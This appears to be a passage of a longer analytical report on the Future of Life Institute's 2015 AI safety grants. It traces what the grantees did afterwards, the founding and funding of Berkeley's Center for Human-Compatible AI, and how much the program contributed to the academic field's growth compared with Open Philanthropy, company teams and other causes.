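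In its annual reports, FLI attributed about $2.6 million of its spending to research grants in 2015, $2.2 million in 2016 and $1.2 million in 2017, or roughly $6 million in all. This total may count some money twice, because FLI had already reported research grants for 2015 but described most of the 2016 payments as first instalments. It described most of the 2017 payments as second instalments of three-year projects, so some of the money had not yet been paid.

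FLI judged the program a success but offered little evidence beyond these totals. In the *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2018) called the first round of grants "successful" while announcing a second. In the annual report, Tegmark repeated his claim that FLI had helped make AI safety mainstream, but conceded that the open letter had covered keeping AI beneficial only "in vague terms".

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had expected later competitions to focus on whichever areas proved most successful. The second competition focused on the safety of machines that match or surpass people at all mental tasks, but FLI gave different reasons for this choice. It said that research on nearer problems was now more firmly established, and that the more distant question was the most controversial and ultimately the most important. FLI did not say that projects on highly capable machines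 had done better than the others in the first round.

No outside evaluator appears to have reviewed the 37 grants. The two funders had seen the proposals the panel rejected, so they could have run a better test than counting papers. They could have compared researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and checked how many in each group were working on safety five years later. The result would have been imprecise because so few projects were near the cutoff, but it would have addressed relabeling directly by showing what similar researchers did without the money.

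## Academic AI safety research in the decade after the grants

FLI's three-year projects were due to end in August 2018. Some of the grantees and their students continued to work on AI safety after the money ran out, as would be expected if the 2015 program had started lasting academic research. But a professor who already planned to study the subject would have done the same, so what each of them was doing before 2015 also matters.

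### What became of the grantees

At least five of the 32 people who led project grants stayed in AI safety, counting anyone who published on it or held a job devoted to it after August 2018.

| Project leader | Employer or base | Later work | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | University | Assistance games; planning the 2025 Singapore agenda | 2025 |
| Michael Wellman | University | Risks of advanced AI in financial markets | 2025 |
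| Katja Grace | Non-profit | AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Company | Led OpenAI's team on aligning language models | By 2021 |
| Thomas Dietterich | University | Detecting unfamiliar cases | 2020 |

The years in the table are minimums, and leaders missing from it may also have stayed, so dividing five by 32 would not give the share who stayed. At least Russell and Wellman meet a stricter rule that requires work from 2025 or 2026.

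The three university professors had all begun the relevant research before FLI existed. Their long records are good evidence that the subjects were worth studying, but do little to show that the professors continued because of FLI's money.

Dietterich is the best exception, because he described the grant as a new start. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, he said it would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'". As a grantee, he had a reason to give the grant generous credit, but his later papers on objects from unknown categories are consistent with what he said.

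For some of the others, staying in the field and leaving it would look much the same. André Platzer worked on proofs about machines such as cars before, during and after the grant's first months. If he stopped calling this work AI safety in 2018, the count of safety researchers would fall by one even if his research stayed the same.

The program was most likely to change the careers of younger people. Christiano, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt were doctoral students when they came to Puerto Rico, and each later took part in the program. However, they made the trip before Musk had promised any money, so the grants cannot have created their interest in AI safety. At most, the money let them spend more time on the subject or gave them a respectable way to present it to a university.

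As a student, Steinhardt wrote the paper on unlabeled data with Percy Liang and organised a workshop at a major conference. FLI also lists him as the person responsible for the SPARC summer program, and by April 2017 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was the first author of both 2016 Berkeley papers, on the assistance game and the off switch. Scott Garrabrant was the first author of three papers on FLI's list, but he did this work at MIRI, which would probably have supported it without FLI.

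The lists of participants in MIRI's 2016 colloquium, which the Future of Life Institute includes among the workshops it funded, contain several names that recur in later research:

- Andrew Critch of MIRI and David Krueger, then at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, wrote the 2020 research agenda known as ARCHES.
- Jan Leike, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, was the second author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.
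- Ryan Carey, then at the Cambridge centre on existential risk, published his criticism of Berkeley's assistance game in 2018.
- Daniel Filan, then at the Australian National University, was still publishing on alignment in 2021.

Critch, Leike and Carey already worked for organisations that studied AI risk, so the colloquium did not recruit them to the field. Krueger and Filan came from ordinary university departments or institutes and are more likely to have been recruited there. But people who spend a June weekend at a MIRI workshop are probably already curious about the subject. The meetings may have done more to introduce such people to one another than to persuade them.

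Some researchers trained at universities and non-profits soon left for companies. By early 2017, according to the guest post for AI Impacts, several key researchers had moved from MIRI, FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The post gives a rough estimate that companies spent $300,000 a year on each safety researcher, including overheads and computing. That would have paid for about five of FLI's projects at $60,000 each. A university could not match a company's offer with a grant of that size, and some researchers may also have preferred to work where the most capable systems were.

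Whether researchers' moves to companies count against the grant program depends on its aim. The open letter called for research, which researchers can do as well at DeepMind as at Stanford, perhaps better. But professors who leave for companies stop training the doctoral students that an academic field needs to last.

### The Berkeley center

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell launched at Berkeley in August 2016, is the most substantial academic institution directly linked to the project grants. Its founding group included Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths of Berkeley, and four professors from Cornell and Michigan. Two of those four, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, led their own FLI projects.

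When the center opened, Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, quoted Russell as saying that the group's work, "funded previously by FLI", was already leading to surprising ideas. He hoped to find doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and to start training people to carry the research forward. The group had already begun teaching in the spring of 2016, during the grant's first year, when Russell, Griffiths and Dragan gave a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI", a name the center would later use. The Future of Life Institute lists the course among the results of its program.

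Russell did not have enough money to start a center, and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to fund one. It described his other funding as about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, most of which was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce the center without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else who might soon provide it.

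Open Philanthropy's grant looks decisive. It came to about $1.1 million a year over five years, roughly ten times Russell's annual funding from FLI if that grant lasted three years. Open Philanthropy had also talked with him several times before about supporting his work. It valued him because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI. That reputation owed much more to his textbook and public statements than to the FLI grant, which had been running for a year.

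*PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), an announcement from TerraSwarm, a research program that also supported Abbeel, names FLI and the Leverhulme Trust as additional funders of the center's research. This is probably the same money that Open Philanthropy had listed as Russell's existing support. If so, FLI helped pay for research that the center took over, and recording a second contribution to the center would count the same money twice.

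FLI's grant most likely helped the center start with results to show. The paper on assistance games came out the same year and gave new students a precise problem to work on. Without FLI's grant, the group might have produced these results a little later, or at the same time with DARPA's money.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting a center also suggest a weakness in FLI's method. Open Philanthropy expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it. From its study of philanthropy, still in progress, it had the impression that new academic centers were a very common part of successful efforts to build a field. FLI had spread most of its money over small projects, which let it try more ideas, but a student who became interested through one of them might find nobody else in the department to talk to and no job in the subject afterwards.

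UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI has lasted. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among Open Philanthropy's advisers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended a further $200,000 in November 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the first grant.

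These three grants total $17.7 million, about 2.6 times the amount FLI recommended for all 37 of its grants. In 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, three times as many as attended the Puerto Rico conference. FLI can claim some credit for the center's start, but Open Philanthropy provided most of the money that sustained it.

### A workshop, some courses and a new agenda

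Open Philanthropy also singled out a workshop that came out of the grants as good for the field. Steinhardt and five others held "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York on 23 June 2016. All six organisers had ties to the grant program. Dietterich, Liang and Adrian Weller led FLI projects, and Critch and Jessica Taylor were from MIRI, which also had a grant.

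The participants discussed problems familiar to machine learning researchers. One was how to train a classifier that stays reliable when an attacker tampers with its training data or the cases it has to judge. Another was how a system that learns by trial and error can avoid rare disasters when its model of the world is wrong. They also considered how to guarantee that a learned rule respects a required order of events, as when a robot must check that a room is empty before locking the door. Some of the advice was practical, such as using a "red team" to corrupt the data.

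The subject matter makes this a better sign of field-building than a meeting of people who already agreed with MIRI. A student could work on any of these problems, publish at an ordinary conference and find an academic job, whatever their views on superintelligence. An organiser, probably Dietterich, told the Future of Life Institute that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". The organiser was helping to build that community, but the judgment agrees with Open Philanthropy's.

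Open Philanthropy wrote that the grant supported the workshop. Interest in reliable machine learning already existed, so others would probably have held a similar meeting before long without it, but it is less likely that they would have asked MIRI's staff to organise it with professors from Stanford and Oregon State.

Grantees also taught. Joshua Greene gave a graduate seminar at Harvard called "Evolving Morality: From Primordial Soup to Superintelligent Machines". Evans produced an interactive online textbook about inferring preferences, and Kristen Brent Venable taught an independent study course on ethics for AI. Such courses can influence people who never receive a grant, though nobody appears to have tracked what the students did afterwards.

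"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which the online *Timeline of AI safety* calls a landmark paper, appeared in 2016. By February 2017 it had become one of the main alternatives to MIRI's research program. AI Impacts still described MIRI's program as the largest coherent one, and its guest author argued that the field needed more principal investigators within AI to advance the "Concrete Problems" agenda. FLI had funded 32 project leaders a year and a half earlier, but most of them had their own subjects to pursue, and the program had not yet supplied enough senior people for that agenda.

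### The next grants

By 2017 the first projects were finishing, and a guest author for AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the current academic grants would end. The author hoped FLI would fund a second round in time for existing grantees to move on to new projects.

FLI announced its second grant competition about eight months before the last projects from the first were due to end. It had narrowed the subject to highly capable machines, so a professor who had used a first-round grant to make image classifiers more reliable would have had to change direction to win another.

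In July 2021, FLI announced a $25 million grants program with money from a new donor, the programmer Vitalik Buterin. This was two and a half times what Musk had pledged. In 2023, FLI again funded at least one of its original grantees, AI Impacts.

These later programs show that FLI itself became a lasting funder of the field, which a list of the 37 projects leaves out. Its organisers learned how to run a scientific competition in 2015 and could use that experience again. But Buterin's gift came six years later, and the success of the first competition is only one of many possible reasons for it.

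The US government followed more slowly. The National Science Foundation's 2023 program is much weaker evidence of FLI's influence than the agency's 2015 invitation, because by 2023 language models had made AI safety a public issue and the agency had many other reasons to act.

### How the money grew

The funding estimates in a post on AI Impacts best show the program's place in the field's early growth. They assume that FLI's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016 and 31 per cent in 2017, because universities take several months to process a grant.

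One can roughly estimate how much of each year's total came from FLI. Bostrom's center is best left out because it followed its own schedule. The other 36 grants add up to about $5.2 million.

| Year | Estimated spending in the field | From FLI's 36 other grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | None | 0% |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | None | 0% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.9 million | 29% |
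| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $1.6 million | 15% |

The FLI column is slightly too high because a few of the 36 grants funded work on near-term policy, which the totals exclude. Even so, the program probably accounted for more than half of the field's growth in 2016. According to the post, FLI's grants triggered the growth in small technical projects that year, and most of the funding for academic technical research came through FLI.

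The table also shows that FLI was the leading supporter of academic technical research on AI safety for only about two years before larger funders overtook it. Spending in the field nearly doubled in 2015, before the grantees had spent anything. The post attributes most of that rise to MIRI and to the first researchers in industry. In 2017 the field's spending was expected to grow by another $3.9 million while spending from FLI's grants fell.

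Much more money came later. Open Philanthropy's three grants to the Berkeley center and its 2020 grant to MIRI alone total $25.4 million, nearly four times the 2015 program. In 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, people who had become rich through cryptocurrency gave to MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, began to fund grants through a new organisation in Berkeley.

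The number of organisations grew just as fast. In 2014 two institutes did almost all the work, but by 2016 AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programs. FLI's grants must explain a good part of this rise, since a university was counted once one of its professors won a grant. Many of the new programs consisted of a single professor and funding for part of a student's salary.

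Companies still employed few safety researchers at the end of 2016. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time, most of them recent hires. OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 each. MIRI, a nonprofit, had seven research fellows. These figures rest partly on conversations and hiring gossip, but they show that when FLI's program began, a few dozen part-time academics could make up much of the field.

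The field's boundaries are harder to draw in 2026 because developers train general AI assistants partly with human feedback. Counting all such training as safety research would include a large part of the AI industry, but leaving it out would exclude one of the best-known results of research on value alignment. The choice also affects how much of the field is in universities and how much is in companies, since companies do most of this training. FLI's $7 million is small under either definition, because Open Philanthropy's renewal for one center was larger.

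### Other explanations for the growth

Several other developments began around the same time or earlier. In a blog post, *The AI Safety Landscape*, the stock-market investor Peter (2016) recalled that two and a half years before, Yudkowsky could somewhat plausibly complain that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on the danger from AI. In 2016, Peter heard a MIRI talk that was hard to distinguish from one by a speaker with mainstream AI connections. He believed that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had triggered much of the change.

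AI Impacts also dates the field's fast growth from the publication of Bostrom's book. The book came out before the conference, the letter and the grants, so it could have contributed to all three. If it did, some of the program's apparent effect was due to the book. But without grants to hire students, some of the professors worried by Bostrom's arguments might not have acted on their concern.

Progress in deep learning, which Selman had already linked to the change of mood in January 2015, better explains what happened over the long run. It gave researchers real systems to test and led companies to set up safety teams. OpenAI began in December 2015, three months after FLI's projects were due to start, and could offer researchers high salaries and access to new systems.

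The program's largest gap was in research on large neural networks, which became the main subject of AI safety research as deep learning advanced. Much of the later work therefore did not grow directly out of the 2015 projects. For example, proofs about robots and translations of questions about American rivers would have been of little use to a researcher who began studying the internals of language models in 2023.

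Open Philanthropy's later grants are harder to treat as a separate cause. It was interested in the risks of advanced AI before FLI's competition, and early in 2016 it made them a major priority for the year. But the competition had given its staff an early look at the available researchers and at Daniel Dewey, its future program officer. FLI deserves some credit for the later grants if this made them larger, earlier or better, but very little if Open Philanthropy would have learned the same things from a few months of conversations.

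Public alarm after 2022 can explain only the latest part of the growth, because the Berkeley center, the company teams and most of the grants above already existed by then. But the alarm brought in many people who had probably never heard of the 2015 program, so comparing the field in 2015 with the field in 2026 gives almost no evidence of FLI's effect.

### How much the program may have mattered

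The most convincing case for the program rests on its timing and the people it brought in. The president of AAAI held a grant. In July 2015 Etopia News quoted him urging other funders to join FLI, and in February 2016 he gave his presidential address on "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence". In late June 2016, within five days of the ICML workshop, he and Manuela Veloso spoke at a White House workshop on AI safety in Pittsburgh. Doctoral students who wanted to work on the subject could now point to such professors when a supervisor objected.

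In 2017, Open Philanthropy also had the impression that popular articles had become more accurate about the risks of AI and more sympathetic to the people who worried about them. It did not know how much of this the program had caused.

It also briefly suggested that its involvement with the grants might have increased Dario Amodei's engagement with AI safety, though it was less confident of this than of the program's other benefits. Amodei was already advising a funder on the risks of AI by then, so he did not need FLI to introduce him to the subject. He later co-founded Anthropic, and even a small influence on that decision could outweigh all 43 publications on FLI's list. Nobody can measure that influence, and whether it would count in the program's favour depends on one's view of companies that study safety while building ever more capable systems.

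A sceptic can accept most of this and still conclude that the grants mattered little. Dietterich, Russell and Selman signed the open letter before anyone could apply for a grant. The letter gave the subject much of its respectability and cost almost nothing. The most promising young researchers were already interested in AI safety, the professors mostly continued their earlier work, and larger funders arrived within a year or two.

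The two sides disagree mainly about how a research field grows. Suppose 10 people would have worked on academic AI safety in 2016 without the grants, and 15 did with them. If most people enter the field because someone in it taught them, and the number of researchers doubles every three years, there would be 80 in 2025 without the grants and 120 with them. If instead companies hire 500 people regardless of what universities do, the totals would be 510 and 515, and the grants would have had little effect on the field's size.

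Some of the field's growth came out of the grants, and some had other causes. Berkeley's group used early grants to develop a research problem, taught a course on it and then trained students at a center. The company teams and the interest after 2022 are much better explained by other causes. The program's effect was probably largest in universities and in the first few years, when a grant of $130,000 could make a professor one of the better-funded people in the subject. It may well have brought some academic work forward by a year or two, but there is little reason to think that universities would still be ignoring AI safety in 2026 without it.
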